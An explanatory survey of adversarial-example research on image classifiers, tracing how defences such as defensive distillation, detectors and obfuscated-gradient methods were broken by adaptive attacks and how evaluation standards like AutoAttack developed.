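They tested the defence with the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which some of them had designed earlier. It uses gradients to find the pixels that most favour a chosen wrong class, changes them by a large amount and repeats, stopping once it has altered more than 112 values. The researchers took 100 images from each of two standard collections, MNIST, which contains small grey images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which contains small colour pictures of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. They tried to turn every image into each of the nine wrong classes, making 900 attempts per collection.

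| Training temperature | Attack success, MNIST | Attack success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

At the highest temperature, only four of the 900 attempts on MNIST succeeded. Distillation changed accuracy on ordinary images by less than 1.4 percentage points. With distillation, the average size of the gradients was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with eight without it. The researchers took this as evidence that the network had become smoother.

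They left other attacks to future work. They also doubted that knowing about the defence would help an attacker, because they considered existing attacks close to optimal for any model. In July 2016, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that the defence also stopped the fast gradient sign method.

### Why the gradient was zero

That same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016) explained what had happened in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. During training at a temperature of T = 100, the softmax divides every score by 100, so the network learns scores about 100 times larger. Carlini and Wagner added up the sizes of the ten scores for each image and found an average total of 5.8 in an ordinary MNIST network and 482 in a distilled one. The scores stay this large when the temperature is set back to 1 and the softmax no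 longer shrinks them.

In a simplified network with two classes, a lead of 4 for the correct score gives the wrong class a probability of 1.8%. At T = 100, a distilled network needs a lead of 400 to give the same probability. At T = 1, that lead makes the probability of the wrong class e⁻⁴⁰⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁷⁴. The size of the gradient of a probability p is p(1 − p) times the rate at which the lead changes, and p(1 − p) shrinks from roughly 0.018 to 10⁻¹⁷⁴. Neural networks usually use 32-bit numbers, which cannot represent positive values smaller than about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computed gradient is zero and the attack has no direction to follow.

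None of this makes the labels harder to change. Dividing all the scores by 100 doesn't change their order, so a distilled network gives every image the same label at T = 1 as at T = 100, and an image that fools it at one temperature also fools it at the other.

Carlini and Wagner divided the scores by T before computing the gradient and slightly changed how JSMA chooses pixels. The modified attack succeeded on 96.4% of images against a network distilled at T = 100, altering about 36 pixels on average. It succeeded on 86% against an ordinary network, but they warned that the comparison was unfair because they had tuned the attack for distillation. They advised finding out why an attack fails before crediting the defence.

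The zero gradient does not explain every failed attack. A version of JSMA that works on raw scores avoids the softmax, but it weights all changes in a score equally, even those that do not affect the result, and larger scores make this flaw worse. The fast gradient sign method still failed after Carlini and Wagner divided the scores by T, and they could not explain why.

### An attack built on raw scores

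In August 2016 Carlini and Wagner published a stronger attack that does not use the softmax at all. For an image x and a chosen wrong class, it looks for the change δ that solves

minimise ‖δ‖² + c × f(x + δ),

where ‖δ‖ is the L2 size of the change and

f = the larger of (highest score among the other classes − score of the chosen class) and −κ.

Suppose the chosen class has a score of 3, the leading class has 8 and κ is 0. Then f is 5, and the attack can reduce it by raising the chosen class's score or lowering the leading class's. Once the chosen class's score matches or exceeds the other, f stays at zero and the attack only has to minimise the size of the change to the input. A lead of 400 would not hinder the attack, because the gradient of a difference between raw scores does not vanish as the difference grows.

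The constant c sets the balance between the two aims. If c is too small, the label never changes, and if it is too large, the attack changes the image more than necessary. The program tries 20 values of c for each image, narrowing the search each time, and takes up to 10,000 gradient steps for each value. It computes the pixel values with a function whose output stays between 0 and 1, so the result is always a valid image.

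Carlini and Wagner chose f after comparing seven candidates. With the best one, the attack found changes about a third as large as with the worst. Cross-entropy, the measure of error that earlier papers had mostly recommended, did poorly. Its gradient grew about 500,000-fold between the original image and the adversarial example, so no single value of c suited the whole search.

The attack had a version for each of the three distance measures and succeeded on every image, with or without distillation. The average changes needed to reach a randomly chosen wrong class were as follows.

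| Images and distance measure | Ordinary network | Distilled network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| MNIST, L∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation had added almost no value. That is a little harsh for CIFAR-10, where the necessary change nearly doubled, but 0.023 is still within the usual budget of 8/255. When they repeated the temperature experiment on MNIST, JSMA again succeeded less often as the temperature rose, but the distance the new attack needed had almost no correlation with temperature (−0.05). On a network trained on ImageNet, which contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes, the attack could produce any chosen label by changing each value by a single brightness step.

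### Attacks through a substitute model

Attackers could also get past distillation without using the distilled network's gradients. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot and several colleagues computed adversarial examples on an undefended substitute. Many of these also fooled the distilled network, because distillation had not removed the network's errors. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) extends the point to every defence that relies on gradient masking.

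Biggio and Roli see this as the substitute attack of 2013 under a new name. Papernot and colleagues, who designed defensive distillation, had noted in 2015 that adversarial examples carry over from one network to another, but they used this only to justify assuming an attacker with access to the network. They did not test whether examples from an ordinary network would fool a distilled one.

Carlini and Wagner ran that test, using κ to control how strongly the first network had to prefer the wrong class. The chosen class only has to tie at κ = 0, but has to lead by 20 at κ = 20, which takes a larger change to the image. Nearly all examples made at κ = 20 transferred between two ordinary MNIST networks, but a 100% transfer rate to a distilled network required κ = 40. Carlini and Wagner recommended this test for every new defence, since it works even when a defence blocks gradients completely.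 Biggio and Roli saw the result as support for their preference for confident errors over minimal changes.

Papernot and McDaniel (2017), in *Extending Defensive Distillation*, accepted both breaks of the original defence and proposed a new version that keeps the temperature at 1 and adds a class for suspicious inputs. This time they attacked the defended network directly and through substitutes, with and without the defence. A gap between the results would have suggested gradient masking, but the results were similar. However, an attack based on Carlini and Wagner's could still evade the new version at some settings, and Papernot and McDaniel called their evaluation, which used only MNIST, preliminary.

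### Ten detectors and three attackers

Other groups stopped trying to label altered images correctly and tried to detect and reject them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such detectors from seven papers. They took three levels of attacker knowledge from Biggio's 2013 work:

- The unaware attacker targets the classifier and does not know that there is a detector.
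- The fully informed attacker knows the detector and all its parameters.
- The partly informed attacker knows how the defender trained the detector, but has neither its parameters nor the exact training data.

An attacker who doesn't know that a detector is in use is the easiest to stop, yet six of the ten detectors did much worse against such an attacker than their designers had believed. The designers had mostly tested against weak attacks such as JSMA and the fast gradient sign method. One detector, a second network that takes the classifier's inner layers as input, caught 99% of those attacks. On CIFAR-10, it caught 81% of images altered by Carlini and Wagner's attack and also flagged 28% of natural images. Carlini and Wagner found this detector very hard to train, so a better-trained copy might have scored higher. Another detector used a statistical test to decide whether a batch of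 images was natural, and it failed even with a batch of 10,000 altered images.

One detector succeeded on MNIST because of a peculiarity of that dataset. It used principal component analysis, which breaks images into patterns and ranks them by how much they vary. Altered digits contained unusually large amounts of the lowest-ranked patterns. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the image borders, which are almost always pure black in MNIST until an attack leaves faint marks there. CIFAR-10 pictures have no such border, and the detector found no difference between natural and altered ones. Even on MNIST, an attacker who knew about the detector could evade it by not changing the low-ranked patterns.

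For the fully informed attacker, Carlini and Wagner usually merged the classifier and the detector into one function with an extra class, "adversarial", which gets the highest score exactly when the detector flags the input. They then ran their usual attack on the merged function to find images that fool both at once. All ten detectors failed against this attacker. Five made the attacker's task no harder, three made it slightly harder, and two helped noticeably only on simple data. The table shows the average L2 change that the attack needed without and with the defence, for five of the ten.

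| Detector | Unaware attacker | Fully informed attacker: change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier retrained with an "adversarial" class | 98.5% caught (MNIST) | 2.05 → 2.26 (MNIST) |
| Second network reading inner layers | 81% caught, 28% false alarms (CIFAR-10) | 0.169 → 0.227 (CIFAR-10) |
| Comparison with training images in the last hidden layer | Works on MNIST, fails on CIFAR-10 | 2.05 → 3.81 (MNIST) |
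| Random dropout | 75% caught (MNIST), 95% (CIFAR-10) | 2.05 → 3.68 (MNIST) |
| Blurring the image first | 80% no longer misclassified (MNIST) | No increase |

Carlini and Wagner needed two attempts to defeat the dropout detector. Dropout switches off randomly chosen parts of a network, and the detector runs each image through the network 30 times and flags it if the answers vary too much. The detector still caught 60% of the altered images in the first informed attack. The cause resembled the problem with distillation, since the detector measured variation in the softmax probabilities and no value of c worked well. Carlini and Wagner then fixed several random versions of the network and searched for one image that would push all of them towards the same wrong class, which succeeded 98% of the time. They would have reported that the detector had withstood an adaptive attack if they had stopped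 after the first attempt.

They considered dropout the only defence of the ten that was not completely broken. On CIFAR-10, it made the necessary change to an image about five times larger, although people still could not see it. On MNIST, the change was nearly visible.

They imitated the partly informed attacker by splitting the training data in half, training one copy of a defence on each half, and attacking one copy with inputs made against the other. Keeping the parameters secret gave the defender little protection. Against the retrained classifier, 98% of attacks succeeded with an average change of 5.3, compared with 5.1 when neither copy had the defence. Against dropout, 90% succeeded, rising to 98% with changes 15% larger.

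Carlini and Wagner admitted that many of their recommendations might look obvious, but most of the papers they examined had followed none of them. They asked designers to use the strongest known attacks and to show that an attacker who knows the defence also fails. They wanted designers to report more than accuracy, because a detector that is right 60% of the time could be very useful if it never flags a natural image but useless if it flags many. Designers should also give the share of attacks caught when the detector wrongly flags 1% of natural images. Carlini and Wagner wanted tests on more than MNIST, since the detector that did best there against an informed attacker was useless on CIFAR-10. Finally, they asked designers to release their source code. They could not get the code for seven of the ten detectors, even on request, so they had to rebuild those detectors to test them.

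## Nine image defences at one conference, 2018

By early 2018, designers of image defences were following part of Carlini and Wagner's advice by routinely testing against attacks that take many gradient steps. Several new defences seemed to withstand these attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-tested nine of these defences. Seven had scored well because the attacks could not get a useful gradient.

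All nine defences came from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. In a talk, Athalye and colleagues counted 13 accepted papers on defences. They selected the nine that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. The papers they left out included two with proofs and one that claimed robustness only against black-box attackers. Using a fixed rule guarded against the charge that they had picked easy targets.

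They attacked each defence under its designers' own threat model, including the same perturbation budget. The attacker knew everything about the defence except the new random numbers that some defences draw for each image. They first reproduced the designers' results using the designers' weaker attacks, then tried new ones. Only four of the nine teams had released complete source code.

### Rounding and shattered gradients

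Defensive distillation had hidden its gradients as an unintended effect of its arithmetic. Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that results from the way a defence is built, and distinguish three causes.

A defence "shatters" gradients when one of its steps makes them wrong or nonexistent. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros, where the ones are like the marks that the liquid in a thermometer has passed. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The designers wanted to break up the nearly linear behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. But a slight change in brightness usually leaves the row unchanged, so the network's output doesn't change either and an attacker has no gradient to follow.

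Simple rounding has the same effect. Suppose an image has a single pixel with brightness x, a defence g rounds x to the nearest tenth, and the classifier's error on a brightness u is u². At x = 0.52 the classifier receives 0.5, and its error is 0.25. Moving x to 0.521 doesn't change the error, so the gradient is zero and an ordinary attack stops there. But moving x to 0.56 would raise the error to 0.36, because the classifier would then receive 0.6.

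The matching test is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). A gradient calculation has a forward pass, which computes the output, and a backward pass, which works out how the output depends on the input. BPDA keeps the real defence on the forward pass and replaces it with a smooth approximation on the backward pass. If the defence returns something close to its input, the simplest approximation is to pretend that it returns the input unchanged:

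gradient of f(g(x)) at x̂ ≈ gradient of f at the point g(x̂).

In the example, the slope of u² at 0.5 is 1, so the attack raises x. Its first step of 0.02 takes x to 0.54, which still rounds to 0.5. The approximate slope is still 1, so a second step takes x to 0.56 and the error jumps.

An attacker who left the rounding out of both passes would be attacking a different, undefended classifier. At 0.54, the error would appear to have risen to 0.29 when it was still 0.25. Athalye and colleagues found that using the approximation on both passes was many times less effective against thermometer encoding and failed completely against PixelDefend, another of the nine defences.

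For thermometer encoding, they replaced each digit on the backward pass with the amount by which the brightness exceeds that digit's mark, or zero if it falls short. A brightness of 0.66 gives 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06 and four zeros, and rounding these up restores the original row. (Their formula rounds down, apparently a slip, since that would give only zeros.)

In *Thermometer Encoding*, Buckman and colleagues (2018) had reported raising the best accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 from 50% to 79.16%. They combined the encoding with adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples. They knew that ordinary gradient attacks would not work on their network and had designed an attack for its discrete inputs. BPDA reduced the accuracy of the combination to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding kept accuracy at 47%, so the encoding had made the network easier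 to attack. Athalye and colleagues explained that the network had trained against Buckman and colleagues' weaker attack and had not learned to resist a stronger one.

### Randomness and stochastic gradients

Other defences change something at random each time they process an image. In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) resized each image from 299 pixels square to a random size between 299 and 330, then placed it at a random position within a black frame 331 pixels square. This allows about 12,500 combinations of size and position. According to Xie and colleagues' notes to their code, a larger entry that included the method came second in a defence contest at the 2017 NIPS conference.

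A gradient computed once gives the attacker the right direction for only one size and position, which the defence will probably not use again. The designers also tested an attack optimised against a small, fixed set of combinations. Their network still correctly classified 32.8% of the images it had got right before the attack. They dismissed an attack on a much larger set as "computationally impossible" and doubted that it would converge.

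Expectation over Transformation (EOT), a method that Athalye had developed with other colleagues in 2017, does not need to go through every combination. If t is a random transformation, the attacker wants a high average error over all the t that the defence might draw. The gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients, so a sample is enough:

gradient of the average of f(t(x)) ≈ [gradient of f(t₁(x)) + … + gradient of f(t_k(x))] ÷ k.

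The attack draws new transformations t₁ to t_k at every step. Suppose raising a pixel's value increases the error in 80% of draws and lowers it by the same amount in the other 20%. A single draw then gives the wrong direction 20% of the time, but the average of ten draws does so less than 1% of the time.

EOT reduced the accuracy of Xie's defence from 32.8% to zero. To rule out chance successes, Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the network misclassified the image ten times out of ten. They also object in general to limits on the attacker's computing time. They do not regard one defence as more robust than another just because finding an adversarial example takes ten seconds instead of one.

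Breaking some defences requires both methods. Besides plain rounding, Guo and colleagues had tried rebuilding each image from small patches of clean images, a process that is random and has no usable gradient. Athalye and colleagues averaged over the randomness and used BPDA to approximate the gradient of the rebuilding step.

### Long computations and vanishing gradients

The gradient of a long computation is the product of the slopes of its stages, so it can become too small or too large to be of any use to an attacker. If each of 100 stages halves the gradient, about 10⁻³⁰ of it remains, and if each multiplies it by 1.5, it grows by a factor of about 4 × 10¹⁷.

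PixelDefend is a computation of this kind. Before classification, it uses a generative model, a network that has learned which images are likely, to move the input towards a more probable image nearby. Its designers reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and thought that attacking the whole system was impractical, because the gradients would vanish and the attack would take too much computation. BPDA avoids the problem by treating the cleaning step, on the backward pass, as if it left the image unchanged. Accuracy fell to 9%, slightly below chance for ten classes, which agrees with Uesato and colleagues' result.

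Defense-GAN works in a similar way. It has a generator G, which turns a list of numbers z into an image, and it searches for the z whose image is closest to the input. The classifier then receives G(z) instead of the input. In principle, the defence should leave an image alone if the generator can produce it exactly. Athalye and colleagues therefore searched among such images for one that was close to the original x and fooled the classifier:

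minimise ‖G(z) − x‖² + c × ℓ(G(z)),

where ℓ is low when the classifier gives a wrong answer. They call this change of variable reparameterisation. The gradient now passes through the generator only once, so it neither vanishes nor explodes. In the appendix to an earlier version of their paper, Athalye and colleagues report that the search always succeeded on MNIST, with changes about one and a half times as large as an undefended network required.

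These images would defeat a perfect version of Defense-GAN, but they did not defeat the real one. Its search for the closest z is imperfect, so it often replaced the attacker's image with a different one that the classifier got right. BPDA did better, succeeding 45% of the time and leaving 55% accuracy. Defense-GAN was the only defence that was only partly broken, because of its imperfect search.

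The 55% may well be too high. *On Breaking Deep Generative Model-based Defenses and Beyond* (Chen, Xie and Zhu, 2020) recovered a better gradient by going back over the last few steps of Defense-GAN's search. It compared this attack with BPDA on networks that distinguish handwritten 3s from 5s, but did not repeat the 2018 test. When z contained 32 numbers, the new attack needed an average L2 change of 5.57 and BPDA needed 7.13. With eight numbers, the averages were 5.76 and 11.60. BPDA relies on the attacked image staying close to something the generator can produce, and a generator with fewer input numbers can produce a narrower range of images.

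### Claimed and re-tested accuracy

The table compares the designers' own results with the re-test. Budgets are L∞ unless marked L2.

| Defence | Images and budget | Designers' test | Re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding alone | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 80% | 30% |
| Transforming the image first (Guo and colleagues) | ImageNet, smallest L2 budget the designers tried | Over 60% | 0% |
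| Random resizing and framing | ImageNet, 0.031 | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST, L2 | 70% to over 95%, depending on the version | 55% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 0.015 | 16% | 15% |

The other two defences that failed were stochastic activation pruning (SAP), which randomly switches off parts of the network, and a detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality (LID). LID is computed from the distances between an image and its nearest neighbours inside the network, and it tends to be higher for adversarial examples. Ma and colleagues had attacked their own LID detector, but every attack failed. They used a gradient based on the image's current neighbours, which change as the attack alters the image.

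Athalye and colleagues avoided that problem by attacking the classifier as if there were no detector, but pushing it to be very confident in its wrong answers. The detector accepted 97% of the resulting images as natural, compared with 98% of unaltered ones. Their attack ignored the defence, yet it was stronger than the adaptive attack the designers had used.

The two defences that did not mask gradients were both forms of adversarial training. Madry and colleagues' version kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, and the re-test did not contradict its designers' claims. Na and colleagues' cascade version, which trains one network partly on examples made against another, also performed about as its designers had reported. But its accuracy was only about 15% at the smaller budget of 0.015, where Madry's version kept over 70%, which shows that a network can have usable gradients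 and still be easy to attack.

Na's team had tested its defence with Carlini and Wagner's strong attack, so its published figure looked poor beside the 80% for thermometer encoding. Ranking the nine papers by their headline numbers would have favoured those with the weakest tests.

### Five warning signs

Designers could have noticed some of these problems in their own results. Athalye and colleagues list five signs that an attack is failing because of masked gradients, some of which Carlini and colleagues repeated in their 2019 guide:

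- **A single-step attack beats an iterative one.** An iterative attack can keep correcting its course, so it should do at least as well. If it does worse, it has probably got stuck at a point where the gradient no longer leads anywhere useful.
- **A black-box attack beats a white-box one.** Extra knowledge should never hurt an attacker. Buckman's team had reported 80% accuracy against their white-box attack, but only 67% against images made to fool a different network.
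- **An attack with no limit on the change does not always succeed.** In principle, such an attacker can always succeed. The designers of Defense-GAN had run an attack of this kind, and it fooled their strongest version less than 5% of the time. Ma's attack on the LID detector had no limit either and never succeeded.
- **Random guessing finds adversarial examples that gradients miss.** Random changes rarely do harm, so if 100,000 of them within the budget turn up an error that the gradient attack missed, the gradient is misleading.
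- **A larger budget does not bring more successes.** The larger budget allows every change that the smaller one does and many more, so the success rate should clearly rise.

These checks may miss some cases of masking. Madry's team had run all of them, which is one reason Athalye and colleagues trusted that result.

In a second talk, Athalye and colleagues said that the designers had made a serious effort at evaluation, devoting about half of most papers to it, but thought that they had the wrong aim. An evaluation should be a real attempt to prove the defence wrong, and the designer can claim that the defence works only if that attempt fails. The adaptive attack must also come after the design is final. If the designer then changes the defence to stop that attack, the new version must be tested with a new attack, just as a model tuned on its test data must be tested on fresh data.

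### Replies and a correction

Athalye and colleagues showed their results to the designers, and a few responses are on record. Guo's team suggested that rebuilding images from patches might work better against an attacker who did not know exactly how the defence did it, a narrower threat model than the white-box one in which the defence had failed. Ma's team stressed that they had never intended LID as a defence. Soon afterwards Goodfellow, one of the designers of thermometer encoding, co-wrote *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), which accepts that the re-test "broke several defenses" and disputes none of the results.

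Another objection was that the re-test mostly attacked each method alone, although several designers had proposed combining theirs with adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues conceded that they had not usually tested the combinations. In the two cases they report, adding PixelDefend to adversarial training gave no improvement over adversarial training alone, and adding thermometer encoding made the result worse. They give no such figures for Xie's or Guo's defence.

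*Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (Dhillon and Carlini, 2020) reported the most serious problem with the re-test, which was that the 2018 attack on SAP had been run on a faulty copy of the defence. Guneet Dhillon was the lead author of the SAP paper, and Carlini, who had written the copy, took sole responsibility for the error.

SAP makes r random draws from the m neurons in a layer, favouring those with larger values, and switches off any neuron it never draws. If a neuron has probability p of being chosen in one draw, it stays on with probability

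q = 1 − (1 − p)^r.

Dhillon's team set r equal to m, which keeps a neuron of average size on about 63% of the time. To make up for the lost accuracy, they averaged the network's outputs over many runs. Carlini's copy left out the averaging, and he had to double r to get the accuracy on ordinary images back to about 83%. An average neuron then stayed on about 86% of the time, so the copy was much less random than the original defence.

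When Dhillon and Carlini ran the 2018 attack on a correct version of SAP, it produced the chosen wrong label on fewer than half of the images, even after more than 10,000 steps. But images made to fool the network without SAP succeeded 70% of the time, which is the second warning sign on the list. Dhillon and Carlini therefore kept SAP on the forward pass and left it out of the backward pass. This reduced accuracy to 0.1%, so the original verdict on SAP was right even though it was based on a flawed experiment.

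Anyone can check a successful attack, but only by running it on the real defence. Dhillon and Carlini could find the error because both teams had released their code, and they thought the need for a different value of r should have alerted Carlini to it in 2018. They also warned against treating BPDA as a fix for every masked gradient. Its gradients are deliberately inexact, and in many cases using it weakens the attack.

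## Thirteen adaptively tested defences and a standard attack, 2020 onwards

The 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues turned the lessons of these re-tests into a checklist. Its nine authors included Carlini and Athalye, who had broken many defences, and Papernot, Goodfellow and Aleksander Mądry, who had designed some. They added a rule only if they knew of several published evaluations whose flaws it would have exposed. Many of the rules are ways to check that the attack itself is working.

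| Rule | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| Double the number of attack steps and check that the success rate stays the same | The attack stopped too early |
| Start the search from several random points near the image | The attack got stuck where the gradient is misleading |
| Use attacks of different kinds, at least one of them without gradients | Several near-copies of one attack failed for the same reason |
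| Test with attacks that the training did not use | The model learned to resist only the attack it trained on |
| Fix a random defence's choices and attack it again | The attack was faulty, and the designer credited the randomness |
| Try a new attack on a model known to be weak | The attack could not have broken anything |
| Report accuracy on unaltered inputs | The defence ruins ordinary performance |
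| Compare with re-tested figures for older defences | The designer measured progress against a refuted number |

On small colour images, a gradient attack usually needs between 100 and 1,000 steps, but breaking one defence took a million. Carlini and colleagues see little point in limiting the number of steps, since hardly any real attacker could run 100 but not 1,000. They also ask designers to release their trained models as well as their code. In the 2018 re-test, Athalye's team had spent five times as long rebuilding defences as attacking them.

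The guide warns readers not to follow the list mechanically. A useless defence could pass every check, and Mądry's adversarial training, one of the strongest defences known, does not meet all of them.

### Thirteen more defences

A year later, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, looked at whether evaluations had improved. By their count, the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks had risen from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They chose thirteen defences, each illustrating a different idea, from three leading conferences and reported on every one they had chosen. They got past all thirteen, and in most cases the defended model was no more robust than one without the defence.

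The attacks on the thirteen defences needed no new techniques. Many designers had taken an adaptive attack from an earlier paper and run it without considering how to change it for their own defence. Tramèr and colleagues thought that earlier papers, including some of their own, had encouraged this by showing only the final, successful attack, so they also described their failed attempts.

### Hiding the gradient on purpose

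k-Winners-Take-All, a defence by Xiao and colleagues, is unusual because its designers set out to make the gradient useless. In each layer, the network keeps only the largest values and sets the rest to zero. The version Tramèr and colleagues tested keeps a tenth of them. Suppose a layer produces 5, 3, 2.9 and 1 and keeps two. The next layer receives 5, 3, 0 and 0. If a tiny change to the image turns the 2.9 into 3.1, the next layer receives 5, 0, 3.1 and 0 instead, which is a very different signal.

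The network's error therefore jumps even when the image changes by less than 0.1%. Between jumps the error is nearly flat, and a gradient computed there describes only that small stretch.

Xiao and colleagues reported 13.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255, and 50.0% when they added adversarial training. They had used gradient attacks of 20 to 40 steps and what they called the strongest black-box attack, which uses images made to fool a separately trained copy of the network. Tramèr and colleagues disagreed that this attack was the strongest, because two copies trained from different starting points can work quite differently internally. Even the best attacks of this kind usually succeed less than half the time, so they can seldom refute a claimed accuracy of 50% or less.

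Tramèr and colleagues first ran an ordinary gradient attack for 400 steps. The error went up and down, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by luck. They then estimated the slope over a wider area by averaging results from 20,000 randomly shifted versions of the image at each step. This largely cancelled out the jumps and left the general trend. After 100 such steps, accuracy was 0% for the plain version and 0.16% for the version with adversarial training.

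This takes about two million evaluations per image, but the designers had set no limit on the attacker's computing time. Adversarial training alone keeps a network of this type above 40% accuracy, so the defence had removed nearly all of that benefit. Thermometer encoding had done the same on a smaller scale in 2018.

### Error-correcting codes

Verma and Swami borrowed an idea from telecommunications, giving each class a code word and training a separate network to predict each digit. For example, the code words might be 00111 for "cat", 11001 for "dog" and 11110 for "ship". If one network errs on a picture of a cat and the result is 00011, the nearest code word is still "cat". Because each network had a different task, Verma and Swami hoped that a change to the picture that misled one would not mislead the others.

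The designers reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031 and nearly 40% at a budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn every picture plain grey. They took the rapid fall in accuracy as the budget grew as evidence against gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues pointed out that accuracy should have fallen much further.

The cause was in the code, which squeezed each network's score into the range from 0 to 1, took a logarithm, applied the softmax and then took another logarithm to measure the error. Even when exponentials and logarithms cancel out mathematically, a computer's limited precision can ruin the gradient.

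Tramèr and colleagues removed the squeezing step and the extra logarithm from the function they attacked. They also replaced the usual measure of error with the difference between raw scores that Carlini and Wagner had used against distillation. Accuracy fell below 20%. They then aimed at each of the nine wrong classes in turn, tried five random starting points for each, and kept any image that succeeded along the way. That brought accuracy below 5% without their having to deal with the error-correcting code itself.

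### Keeping the attack simple

Tramèr and colleagues considered simplicity the most important lesson. Their attacks were consistently simpler than the ones the defences' designers had tried. The researchers started with plain gradient steps and added complexity only when those failed. It is fairly easy to find out why a simple attack failed, whereas a complicated one can fail for many reasons.

Their other main advice was to find and attack the part of the defence that matters. A classifier by Li and colleagues used three networks and calculated each class's score from four terms. Only one term differed much between classes, and attacking it alone reduced accuracy to below 5%.

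A detector by Hu and colleagues rejected images that changed label under random noise and images that were too hard to turn into adversarial examples. Hu's team had tested it with an attack that combined four goals in one formula. Tramèr and colleagues instead made an adversarial example that the classifier labelled with high confidence, then moved it gradually back towards the original image until it passed both checks. On CIFAR-10, the classifier mislabelled every image made this way and the detector rejected none of them.

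The table gives results for six of the thirteen on CIFAR-10. The budget is about 8/255 except where noted.

| Defence | Designers' accuracy under attack | Re-test |
|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | Under 5% |
| Group of networks trained to differ (budget 0.01) | 48.4% | 0% |
| Blending the input with other images | 57% | 43.9% |
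| Deleting and rebuilding pixels, with adversarial training | About 50% | 32% |
| One adversarially trained detector per class | 55% | 37% |

Following the checklist would have exposed the weak testing of the defence that used a group of networks, whose designers had run their main attacks for only 10 steps. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%, and running 250 steps cut it to 10%. Three random starts brought it to 7%, and a different kind of attack removed what was left. The original test of the blending defence put its accuracy 13 percentage points higher than the re-test did, but the same network kept 42.5% accuracy without any blending.

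The last row is more troubling because Yin and colleagues, who designed the defence, seemed to Tramèr and colleagues to have done everything right. The defence has a detector for each class and picks the class whose detector gives the highest score. Yin and colleagues tested it with an attack that raised the highest score among the wrong classes. But such an attack can raise every score equally, including the correct one, which leaves the answer unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues instead raised one chosen wrong score relative to all the others. A general checklist does not reliably reveal an error like this, although the guide does include advice to choose a measure of error that fits the defence.

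Twelve of the thirteen teams replied and confirmed the results. Tramèr and colleagues did not conclude that the ideas were worthless. ME-Net, the pixel-deleting defence, surprised them. When they attacked its classifier without the deleting and rebuilding, they could not get accuracy below 10%, although the classifier had never been trained on adversarial examples.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, also noticed that even researchers who tried to follow the 2019 guide could get their evaluations wrong, but they blamed the need to tune every attack by hand. They built AutoAttack, a test that runs the same way on every model.

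The usual attack at the time was projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps while keeping the image within the budget. The user has to choose the step size, and a bad choice can make a weak model look robust. Croce and Hein's version, Auto-PGD, starts with a step of twice the budget, enough to cross the whole permitted range. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41 and 57, and more often after that. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the error, or if the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step size and continues from the best image so far.

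They also changed the measure of error. Cross-entropy, the standard choice, gives a vanishing gradient when a network's raw scores are far apart, as defensive distillation had shown. Their alternative is the difference of logits ratio:

DLR = −(score of the correct class − highest other score) ÷ (highest score − third-highest score).

If the correct class scores 8 and the next two score 5 and 2, the DLR is −3 ÷ 6, or −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by 100 gives −300 ÷ 600, which is still −0.5, so inflating a network's scores can't hide its gradient. The DLR becomes positive only when the network's answer is wrong.

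AutoAttack combines four attacks:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy.
- Auto-PGD with a version of the DLR that aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB (fast adaptive boundary), which looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer.
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients. It changes random squares of the image and keeps the changes that help, for up to 5,000 queries.

Croce and Hein fixed every setting, including the number of steps, and used the same values for all datasets and models, so the user has nothing to tune. An image counts as robust only if the model still classifies it correctly under each of the four attacks.

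Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. It gave a lower accuracy than the designers had reported for all but one of the 49 models without random parts. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. For the exception, accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.03 points higher than under the designers' own attack, which had used 180 random starts.

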